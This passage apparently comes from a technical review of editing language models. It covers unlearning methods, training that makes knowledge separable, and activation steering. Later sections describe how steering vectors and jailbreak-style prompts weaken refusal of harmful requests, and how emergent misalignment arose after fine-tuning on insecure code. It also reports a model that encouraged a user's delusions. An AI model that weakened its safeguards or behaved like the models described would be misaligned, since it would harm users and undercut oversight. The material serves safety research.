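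| Llama 3.1 8B | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on both kinds of text | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless texts only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU came only halfway to matching the model that never saw the harmful texts. It did better on larger models in the Qwen family, where the difference rose from 0.26 with three billion parameters to 0.53 with 32 billion. Which concepts were easiest to separate depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three easiest concepts for most methods on a small Qwen model and among the three hardest for every method on Llama. An editor therefore can't assume that two concepts overlap equally in every network.

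The test has some weaknesses. An older model wrote the harmful texts and a newer one wrote the harmless texts, so differences in style may have made the two sets easier to tell apart. The researchers also didn't tune the methods' settings, and they excluded the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) used these pairs to protect harmless uses more directly. The method finds the main directions of the activity that harmless questions produce in the last quarter of the attention layers, then removes those directions from the update, much as AlphaEdit does for facts. On average, 8 per cent of the dimensions were enough to cover 95 per cent of the harmless activity, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

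The share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with fell from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, while it still complied with every harmless request. Its MMLU score fell by only about one point. But the test on harmless requests measured only whether the model responded instead of refusing, not whether its answers were correct.

Accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell only from 49.3 to 48.0 per cent, so, as Ronchetti says, the model had mostly learned to refuse. In SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused harmful requests to begin with, the method had almost no effect on compliance. In Granite-4.2-3B, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell substantially, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 52.4 to 32.3 per cent. Ronchetti did not compare the method directly with RMU or NPO.

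### Whether the lost abilities should be lost

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that unlearning should produce some of the losses outside the target that have so far counted as damage. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that make a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of data. If the retrained model lacks an ability that the data helped the original model develop, a properly unlearned model must lack it too. A method that preserves the ability may be useful, but they would call it suppression, editing or alignment.

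Their main example is a company that trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission and then has to make the model unlearn that data. The model could refuse every problem in the stolen set, and so pass the usual tests of forgetting, but still be better at mathematics because it was trained on that data.

The conclusion follows from the definition, and it makes sense when someone has a right to have particular data removed. The definition also prevents the mistake of removing knowledge that the remaining data still teaches. If two textbooks teach the same technique and a publisher has one of them removed, a model retrained on the other would still know the technique, so the unlearned model should keep it.

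The same rule gives bad results for hazardous knowledge. Deleting one paper on a dangerous virus would satisfy the rule even if ten other papers left the model just as dangerous. Deleting all of virology might remove the danger, but losing the knowledge needed to develop vaccines would then count as a success. A safety team wants to block a harmful use, whatever text the knowledge came from, and to keep as much other knowledge as it can.

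Yoon and colleagues accept that this goal is worthwhile and object mainly to calling it unlearning. They also consider the practical view that a model has forgotten enough if it reliably withholds the answer. That view is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers and only needs to control what users see. It is much weaker if the company releases the weights, because anyone can then train the model further.

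Their definition also does not account for all of the measured damage. Ling and colleagues report results on a benchmark for removing the text of books, which includes a model retrained without them. On questions about material to be kept, the original model scored 66.9 and the retrained one 69.1. Unlearning lowered the original model's score to 37.2 with gradient ascent and a retain term, 44.6 with NPO and 53.2 with RMU. The lost abilities did not depend on the deleted text, so the methods caused the loss. In Kale and Harris's experiment, too, the model that never saw the harmful texts was more helpful than any of the unlearned ones.

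When a model learned the knowledge in pretraining, training a reference model without that data is usually too expensive. Researchers then can't tell exactly how much of a drop in performance on ordinary biology questions comes from the missing data and how much from the unlearning method. If the goal is safety, the original model's performance on harmless questions is a better standard than the reference model's.

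### Removed or hidden

Knowledge that a model seems to have lost often returns after a little further training. Li and colleagues found that attempts to recover knowledge removed with RMU failed, but Kale and Harris cite later work showing that further training can largely undo RMU. Yoon and colleagues describe similar results with other methods, and add that storing the weights at lower precision can also bring knowledge back.

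Further training can teach any model new facts, so recovering removed knowledge shows that it was only hidden if the model relearns it faster than a model without that knowledge could learn it. Suppose an editor removes 100 facts and someone then retrains the model on ten of them. If the model also recovers the other ninety, it must still have held them in some form, unless they follow from the ten. The best comparison is a model that never saw any of the facts and gets the same extra training.

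Indirect questions can also reveal hidden knowledge. In one version of the Challenger experiment, the RMU model gave 4 per cent of the target facts in response to direct questions, but 80 per cent when the questions identified the disaster indirectly, for example by its date. Scrambling the activations at one layer may block the usual route to a fact but leave the fact in the weights, much as a ROME edit can leave the old answer in other layers.

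Ronchetti trained unlearned models for another 100 steps on hazardous text to see whether they would recover the removed knowledge. Ordinary gradient ascent lost half its effect within 30 steps, while the new method lost none. But the new method had lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, so there was little to recover, and the result is weak evidence that its effect lasts.

If most unlearning only hides knowledge, it can cause side effects without removing the targeted knowledge. The RMU model that could not name chlorophyll after a preface still had that knowledge, since it answered correctly without the preface. Unlearning had also hidden its knowledge of ordinary biology, at least some of the time.

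### Why training had not already removed it

Pretraining rewarded the model for predicting virology papers and people's private details, but the editor wants it to predict them badly. This value discordance explains why training left the knowledge in place, which answers the optimality challenge. The obvious drawback is that the model becomes worse at predicting such text, and the editor intends and accepts this.

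But the answer says nothing about whether anyone can remove the knowledge cleanly. Suppose the forget set makes up a share $q$ of the training data, and the network is at a minimum of the total loss. The slopes for the forget set and for everything else, $g_f$ and $g_r$, must then cancel:

$$q\,g_f + (1-q)\,g_r = 0$$

A very small step that raises the loss on the forget set therefore slightly lowers the loss on everything else. In this sense, a little forgetting is free. Let $q$ be 0.001, and suppose that each unit of movement raises the forget loss by 1 and that the curvature for everything else in that direction is 0.1. A step of length $s$ changes the loss on everything else by about

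$$-0.001\,s + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times s^2$$

which is negative until $s$ reaches 0.02. But making each unwanted token about twenty times less likely means raising the forget loss by 3. A step of that length adds about 0.45 to the loss on everything else.

A retain term helps by steering the update towards directions where this curvature is low. If hazardous and ordinary biology depend on the same weights, there may be no low-curvature direction that removes the hazardous knowledge. An editor can't use value discordance to determine whether one exists, because that depends on how the network stored the two subjects.

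## Training networks so that knowledge can be removed cleanly

How a network stores two subjects depends partly on how its developers trained it. If removing a network's knowledge of biology makes it worse at chemistry because the two share weights, developers could reduce the damage by training the network to store them in separate weights. But the shared weights might not be the cause. Biology and chemistry also share vocabulary and facts, so a network that loses one might get worse at the other even if it stored them separately.

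Earlier evidence can't settle this. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) compared forget and retain sets with low, medium and high entanglement, and every unlearning method did worse when entanglement was high. But the researchers varied entanglement by changing the examples in each set, so the sets may have differed in other ways too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that before unlearning, models recalled a fact in the forget set more easily if it had strong connections to other facts. After a form of gradient ascent, the correlation between connection strength and recall turned negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging between −0.14 and −0.25, so better-connected facts tended to survive less often. With another unlearning method, the correlation stayed positive. These correlations are weak, and they concern facts that the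 editor wanted to remove.

A direct test requires networks that learned from the same text but store what they learned with different degrees of overlap. Gradient routing, a training method designed for removing knowledge, can produce such networks.

### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these changes. The network processes each example as usual, but training then multiplies some of the gradients, which determine how the weights change, by a mask that depends on the example. Where the mask is zero, the example can't change weights through that part of the network. If all biology text changes only one small part of the network, the developer can later delete that part.

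One experiment used gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, to remove its ability to predict text in stories about forests and trees. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of that ability than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also worsened performance on the other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

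Removal was less clean in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Training routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a few neurons in the early layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology, but by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. A short round of training on web text repaired most of the damage. After further training on two biology examples, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

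Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). In their main experiment, they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology, and trained on Wikipedia. The treatment of an article depends on its label:

| Article | While the network predicts the text | Weights that learn |
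|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | The whole network runs | The biology part only |
| Labelled as another subject | The biology part is off | Everything except the biology part |
| Unlabelled | The whole network runs | All of them |

After training, the researchers set the biology part to zero. The training step in the middle row prepares the network for this by making it predict some of the text without that part. SGTM blocks changes to the weights themselves, whereas the original method blocks gradients at the activations, which disturbs the updates to earlier layers and still lets biology text change some shared weights.

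### Why unlabelled text ends up in the right place

Developers will never label every passage about biology, and an unlabelled one can change any weight in the network. Cloud and colleagues proposed that the part of the network reserved for biology still absorbs most of the learning from such passages. Training on labelled articles gives that part features that also help predict unlabelled text about biology. This reduces the prediction error, so the rest of the network learns less from that text.

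Training pushes the right token's score up in proportion to one minus its probability, whereas gradient ascent pushes it down in the same proportion. Suppose that, in a sentence about enzymes, the rest of the network alone would give the right word a probability of 0.1, and the biology part raises this to 0.9. The push falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so the sentence changes the shared weights much less. This works only if the biology part is running, so SGTM leaves it on for unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw no absorption in an older design that ran only one module at a time.

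They also saw absorption spread to related words. They routed only the word "California" to one coordinate of the residual stream, but "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also aligned with it. This is useful when labels are incomplete, but deleting the coordinate would also affect words that nobody chose to route.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled text leaks into the shared weights. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of about 0.7 per cent. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest is tiny by current standards.

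### A controlled test of entanglement

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used SGTM to vary entanglement, without deleting the biology part afterwards. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text. One had ordinary training throughout, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the steps.

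To check that this worked, they averaged each model's final-layer activations over a passage and compared the vectors for biology with those for other subjects. By three measures, the two groups were further apart in models with more SGTM, and the largest increase was between 40 and 60 per cent. Other subjects also moved away from medicine, chemistry and earth science, but three to four times less. Wybitul and colleagues suspect this is because articles in those fields contain unlabelled biology.

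They then applied three unlearning methods to every model. The first was a form of gradient ascent with a retain term, weighted towards tokens the model predicts confidently. The second trained on the retain set while pushing the weights as far as possible from their original values. The third, RMU, scrambled activations on the forget set. They ran four to six settings of each method five times each, and compared the damage when the biology loss had risen by 0.4, which makes the correct tokens about a third less likely.

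| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times lower in the most separated models | About 4 times lower |
| Pushing the weights away | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping error bars | Same order, with overlapping error bars |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

The results for gradient ascent are the most convincing. The six models fell into the same two groups as in the activation measurements, and the benefit extended to medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the retain term didn't protect. For the method that pushes the weights away, the error bars overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. RMU did so little measured damage to unrelated subjects that a fourfold reduction hardly matters in practice, and the model with 20 per cent SGTM did as well as the more separated ones. An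 average loss on ordinary articles would also miss failures like the one in which the RMU model couldn't name chlorophyll after a harmless preface.

In the Eiffel Tower and Louvre example, the unwanted shift is proportional to the overlap between the keys, and by the Taylor argument the damage grows with the square of the shift. Halving the overlap would therefore cut the damage to a quarter, so even partial separation of the keys would help.

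Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone, because SGTM may also change other properties of a model. It concentrates biology in a few neurons, and it may affect how much biology the model knows. Shilov and colleagues found that a fully masked model learned biology so slowly that, before any deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85 per cent less compute. A rise of 0.4 in the loss may therefore not mean the same amount of forgetting in all six models. There was also only one trained model at each level, so the error bars reflect variation between unlearning runs but not between training runs.

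Even so, the data and unlearning methods were the same throughout, which rules out the main alternative explanation for the earlier results. Entanglement probably causes some of the damage, but the factor of four is a rough estimate from small models.

### Leaving the text out

A simpler way to keep knowledge out of a network is never to train on it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter discarded every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

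The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt. In a similar experiment with information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33 per cent relative to chance, and report that useful abilities survived.

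Discarding whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens about medicine, which stood in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent figure was about 30 times less. Knowledge of biology suffered slightly, but knowledge of other subjects didn't. Filtering became more effective as models grew, but it was sensitive to labelling errors. More aggressive filtering could compensate for a poor classifier, but it discards more harmless text.

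Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM directly with filtering, on the Wikipedia data that Wybitul and colleagues later used. They expressed each loss as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could have done without and still matched it:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, earth science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out biology | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | About 96% | 67% | −15% |
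| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because filtered models used the saved steps to train on additional general text. SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, but it damaged related subjects considerably more than leaving out only the biology articles did. Restoring biology knowledge took as much further training after SGTM as after the stricter filter, and seven times as much as after RMU.

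### Several versions from one training run

To give virologists a model with knowledge of virology and everyone else a model without it, a developer would have to train two filtered models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to put knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language into separate modules that the developer can switch on or off. One training run produced five versions that closely matched five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the compute. The match held from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, apart from one anomaly at the largest size. However, they trained the models of 2 billion parameters and above only once.

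With only half the text labelled, the modules had a clearer advantage over filtering. On the removed subjects, the model did as well as an ordinary one after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for filtering. Much of the performance that remained came from general skill with language, which helps with text on any subject.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles so that it could forget single articles. In each layer, 500 neurons are always on, and each article also switches on its own random set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. Facts found in only one article are stored mostly in that article's set, which other articles rarely disturb, while facts that recur are stored in the shared neurons. To forget an article, the software switches on the most similar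 article's set instead. In tests, this removed facts unique to the article and preserved shared ones, much as retraining without the article did. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate.

With these numbers, however, about 75,000 articles share each neuron. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer could delete an article permanently by setting its neurons to zero, but their tests only switched between sets. Deleting about 55 articles this way would zero half the pool. The method therefore suits a company that runs the model itself better than one that releases the weights, since anyone with the weights could switch a forgotten article's neurons back on.

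| Approach | Largest model | Compute | Labels | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 6.9 billion | Under 1% extra, but a full run for each version | Every document | Whatever harmless text the filter discards |
| Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | A small classifier, and a full run for each version | Every token | A little in neighbouring subjects |
| Original gradient routing | 0.7 billion | A short repair after deletion | 20 words | Heavy until repaired |
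| SGTM | 254 million | About 5% | Some documents | Substantial in related subjects |
| Separate modules | 5 billion | One run for all versions | Worked with half the text labelled | Slight |
| Neurons for each article | 1 billion | One run | The source of every document | None found on four benchmarks |

Gradient routing has also worked on larger models when researchers trained only small additions to an existing network. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove cheating on tasks from models with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. None of these experiments comes close to the scale of training a leading model from scratch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two questions that matter more at that scale: whether models that learn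 more from each example need stricter filtering, and whether they can learn a dangerous ability from harmless text.

### When evolution produces separable parts

Biologists ask a similar question about organisms, where one gene often affects several traits. *How Evolution Learns to Generalise* (2015) explains that a module is a group of traits that vary together but largely independently of other groups. Modularity can help a species adapt quickly, because one part can change without disrupting the rest. *Why don't the modules dominate* (2018) names two leading theories of how modularity arises, one involving specialized patterns of gene activity and the other involving environments that change one part at a time.

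The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes experiments on the theory of changing environments. Evolving systems became modular when separate parts of their goal kept changing, but not when the goal was fixed or changed at random. They became less modular once the goal stopped changing.

Ordinary pretraining resembles the fixed goal, because it rewards a network for predicting one mixture of text with all of the network's parts running. It never rewards the network for working well after a part is removed. SGTM adds something closer to a changing goal, because the network has to predict some articles with the biology part and others without it.

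Training hasn't already made networks easier to edit because nothing rewarded it, so value discordance clearly answers the optimality challenge here. But separating knowledge by subject means that learning one subject can no longer help as much with another, and the figures for SGTM show that this drawback can be substantial. Some of the loss is also unavoidable. Leaving out the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and earth science, even though no edit had changed its weights. Better separation can reduce the damage that editing causes, but it can't replace what the model would have learned about medicine from biology.

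By the same reasoning, anyone editing an ordinary network should expect entanglement, even if the edit itself has a good answer to the challenge. A developer who wants separable knowledge has to decide before training what anyone might later want to remove. Roland and colleagues don't know whether later training as an assistant would strengthen or erode the separation. That training usually pushes the whole network towards a single goal again, so the biological experiments are a reason to check.

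## Steering a model's activations

Adding a steering vector to a trained model's activations while it runs can change its behavior without changing its weights, even if the developer did not plan for edits before training. ROME's update responds to one key, so it acts mainly on prompts that mention the edited subject. A steering vector has no key, and in its simplest form it shifts the activations by the same amount whatever the prompt is about, so it could affect anything the model does.

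### Building and applying a steering vector

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, builds the vector from pairs of answers to the same question. To steer a model on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, one answer in each pair might agree with a user's mistake while the other corrects it. The editor runs the model on both, records the residual stream at the answer, and averages the differences over $N$ pairs:

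$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{+}$ is the activation with the sycophantic answer and $h_i^{-}$ the activation with the other one. Whatever the two texts have in common largely cancels out. When the model later answers a user, the software replaces each activation $h$ at a chosen layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets how much steering is applied and in which direction. A positive value should make the model more sycophantic, a negative value should make it less sycophantic, and zero turns the steering off.

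The same $\alpha$ can be a small change in one model and a large one in another, because the typical size of the activations differs. *How Far Can You Steer?* therefore also reports the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream. If $v$ has length 5 and the stream's typical length is 50, a strength of 2 gives a relative strength of 0.2. The best layer also varied in that study, from between a third and just over halfway through three of the four models to about two thirds of the way through the fourth.

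A steering vector's effect depends on its direction as well as its length. Across 109 settings, the vectors raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 12.4 percentage points. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect on that probability.

Editors can also steer without hand-picked pairs by using a feature that a sparse autoencoder has learned. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which start from only a written description of a character trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a persona vector is again a difference between two averages, and subtracting it can suppress a trait that fine-tuning introduced by accident. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) adds that persona vectors can detect such accidental changes, and that Chen and colleagues proposed steering during training to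 prevent them.

### What steering costs in ability

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 learned features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, at steering strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, no feature changed the model's MMLU accuracy much. Outside that range accuracy fell sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable.

Steering caused side effects even within the tolerable range. Turning up a feature that is active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10 per cent and its age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9 per cent. Some side effects were beneficial, as two features for neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine categories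 tested. The researchers had chosen features by the text that activates them, which did not reliably predict the features' effects. Other researchers have since measured cross-effects among 67 behaviours.

Steering a behaviour can reduce a model's other abilities even when that behaviour doesn't appear. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), strengthening refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a benchmark question, so refusals can't explain the lower scores.

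*How Far Can You Steer?* measured how strongly a model can be steered without losing more than 1, 3 or 5 points on three general tests. It covered four models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, each steered in both directions, for a total of 56 combinations. With a 1-point limit, 32 combinations had no usable steering strength, and only 9 of the other 24 still worked and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 passed, and with a 5-point limit, 43 of 56 passed. The 1-point figure is low partly because a combination passed only if the pessimistic end of its error range was within the limit, and a test of about 1,500 questions can hardly rule out a 1-point loss.

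Staying within the limit on those three tests did not protect other abilities. At the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K's arithmetic problems fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 questions, so the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent, and more where the relative strength was higher.

Steering also worked less well when models wrote freely than when they chose between two answers. It raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Someone who had checked only the multiple-choice results might have steered a model away from hallucination, expecting to make it more truthful.

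The sign of the steering strength can matter as much as its size. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered Qwen2.5-14B on how capable it considers itself as a language model, a trait they call self-awareness. Its accuracy on trivia questions, 62.5 per cent without steering, rose by 1.1 points at a strength of 1 and fell by 9.5 points at −1. Fitting the Taylor form to these two changes gives a slope of 5.3 points per unit of strength, plus a loss of 4.2 points at either strength. Two measurements can't test the formula, but they illustrate how a single ability can have a slope even when the training loss as a whole has none.

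*Why Steering Works* (2026) suggests that steering at high strengths does damage because it moves activations outside the region that the later layers received in training. A small push keeps them in or near that region. This is an assumption of the paper's model, though a plausible one. It doesn't yet give editors a way to calculate a safe strength, and *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that they still choose strengths by ad hoc tuning.

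### Safety audits

A safety audit of steering measures the share of harmful requests that a model answers, with and without the vector.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (March 2026), Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. They steered each model with vectors for traits that have no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness, at strengths up to 1.5 in both directions. When the requests were worded plainly, steering usually changed the share that a model answered by less than 15 percentage points. With simple prompts meant to get round refusals, some vectors raised that share by as much as 57 points and others lowered it by as much as 50.

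The effect of steering on refusal was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusal, as one might guess, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs strengthened it. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made models refuse more requests, including many harmless ones.

Li and colleagues traced these differences to how much each steering vector overlapped with the refusal direction, which earlier research had found by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In five of the six models, the correlation between this overlap and the vector's effect on the share of harmful requests answered was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened refusal and vectors that pointed towards it strengthened refusal. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no correlation.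 The effect was strongest in the largest model, Qwen 32B, where a vector with an overlap of −0.1 would raise the share of harmful requests answered by about 19 percentage points per unit of strength, compared with a vector that had no overlap.

They then removed the overlap. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction with length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v^{\perp} = v - (v\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

If the overlap caused the whole change in safety, removing the refusal direction from the vector should have eliminated that change. In the five larger models, the removal reduced the average change by only 15 to 25 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, only one of which they removed, or that later layers may turn the rest of the vector into a push along the refusal direction.

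### Whether the safety cost can be removed

Li and Kasneci, that audit's first and last authors, revised its explanation in an August 2026 study. They argue that a particular steering vector may do its damage through a direction other than the standard refusal direction. They therefore used gradient descent to learn a direction to remove from each vector, in place of the standard one. The procedure maximises how often the steered model refuses harmful requests, while keeping the intended behaviour close to what the original vector produced and not increasing refusals of harmless requests.

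The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered at a strength of 1. The figures are averages over three steered behaviours and seven kinds of prompt, one of which is plainly worded.

| Steering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
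| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The improvement carried over to kinds of prompt that the procedure had not used, and the corrected vectors kept between 88 and 113 per cent of the intended effect on average. The figure can exceed 100 because the method scales the corrected vector back to its original length. For example, if the method removes the first entry of $(0.6, 0.8)$, rescaling raises the second from 0.8 to 1, which strengthens that entry's effect by a quarter.

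Some harm remains that the averages don't show. With one kind of prompt, the corrected vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at a strength of 1.5 still raised the share of harmful requests that Llama answered by 12.5 percentage points, compared with 47.2 for the original vector. The correction also doesn't restore lost abilities, since scores for general knowledge, arithmetic and trivia were about the same with either vector.

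Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost is a separable part of the vector. Their results show that the cost can be reduced, which is what a developer needs, but are weaker evidence that it can be separated. Removing only a harmful part should return a model to its unsteered level of safety, but both Qwen models ended up safer than that. The rest of the vector must therefore push the model towards refusal, so the procedure may have offset the harmful effect with an opposing one instead of isolating it. Both constraints were also essential. Without the constraint on harmless requests, false refusals in one Llama test rose by 13.2 points.

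Removing two, four or eight learned directions gave no better overall result than removing one. This suggests that the choice of direction matters more than the number, and that the earlier correction did not fail because it removed too few. The right direction also differs between vectors. Removing the average of the directions learned for three behaviours from a sycophancy vector reduced the extra harmful answers from 10.6 to 4.7 points, while removing a direction learned for that vector eliminated them.

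Other experiments suggest that a vector can weaken refusal even if it has no special connection to refusal. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a randomly chosen feature brought refusals close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 audit by Korznikov and colleagues in which even random vectors could weaken refusal. Two random directions in a large space hardly overlap, so those vectors must have weakened refusal by some means other than overlap, perhaps by disrupting the model in general. Outside safety, overlap is a weak guide to cross-effects. Across 1,176 measurements in *How Far Can You Steer?*, the correlation between two vectors' overlap and the cross-effect was only 0.29, and the size of the overlap did not predict the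 size of the effect.

A large overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a good reason to expect a steering vector to make a model less safe, but a small overlap doesn't guarantee that the vector is safe. Even a vector for shortening Qwen2.5-7B's answers raised by 8 percentage points the share of harmful requests that the model answered.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the narrow task of completing programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to open-ended, non-programming questions about power, harm and social views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

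Cao and colleagues showed that a steering vector can produce a similar change. They fine-tuned a model on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same prompts, and used the average difference between their activations as the vector. Then they added this vector to the original model's activations and gave the model harmful requests from many unrelated areas. They counted only answers that were harmful and coherent. On two benchmarks, Qwen3.5-27B gave no such answers before steering. The fine-tuned version gave them to 19.8 and 28.7 per cent of requests, and the steered version to 23.3 and 35.3 per cent. Steering also had a larger effect than fine-tuning in the five other models they tried.

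Several factors determined how bad the result was:

- **Source of the vector.** Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports also had the effect. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase.
- **Strength.** In one series of tests, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5.
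- **Layer.** The effect was strongest when the researchers added the vector a little over a third of the way through the network.
- **Length of fine-tuning.** Three passes through the insecure code gave a more harmful vector than one.

Harmful answers became less common at high steering strength because the model became largely incoherent. At a strength of 5, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. A test that measured only harmful answers would have rated this model as perfectly safe, just as a locality test can give a perfect score to a model that an edit has destroyed.

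The comparison with Betley's result is looser than the shared name suggests. Betley's models gave bad answers to open-ended questions, while Cao and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, which is closer to what the safety audits measured. Cao and colleagues also took their vector from a model that was already misaligned. The experiment therefore shows that a vector can transfer misalignment from one set of weights to another, but it gives little reason to think that a vector for politeness would have the same effect. They describe more direct evidence from a 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan, in which vectors that steered a model towards writing vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts.

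### Keeping activations in their normal range

Adding a fixed vector moves every activation, including those that needed no change. An alternative is to set a limit and move only the activations that cross it. If $v$ has length 1 and $p = v\cdot h$ measures how far an activation already points in its direction, the three operations in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) change $p$ as follows:

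$$\text{addition: } p + s \qquad \text{cap: } \min(p, \tau) \qquad \text{floor: } \max(p, \tau)$$

where $s$ is the strength and $\tau$ the limit. With a floor of 2, an activation at 3 stays where it is and one at −1 moves up to 2. Adding 3 to everything would also bring the second to 2, but it would push the first to 6, perhaps beyond anything the later layers have encountered.

*The Assistant Axis* applied steering to a model's character. The researchers computed an axis by taking a model's average activations when it answered as its usual assistant self and subtracting the average when it played other roles, such as a hermit or a ghost. They found that activations drifted away from the assistant end of this axis during therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one simulated conversation, Qwen 3 32B ended up encouraging a user's delusions.

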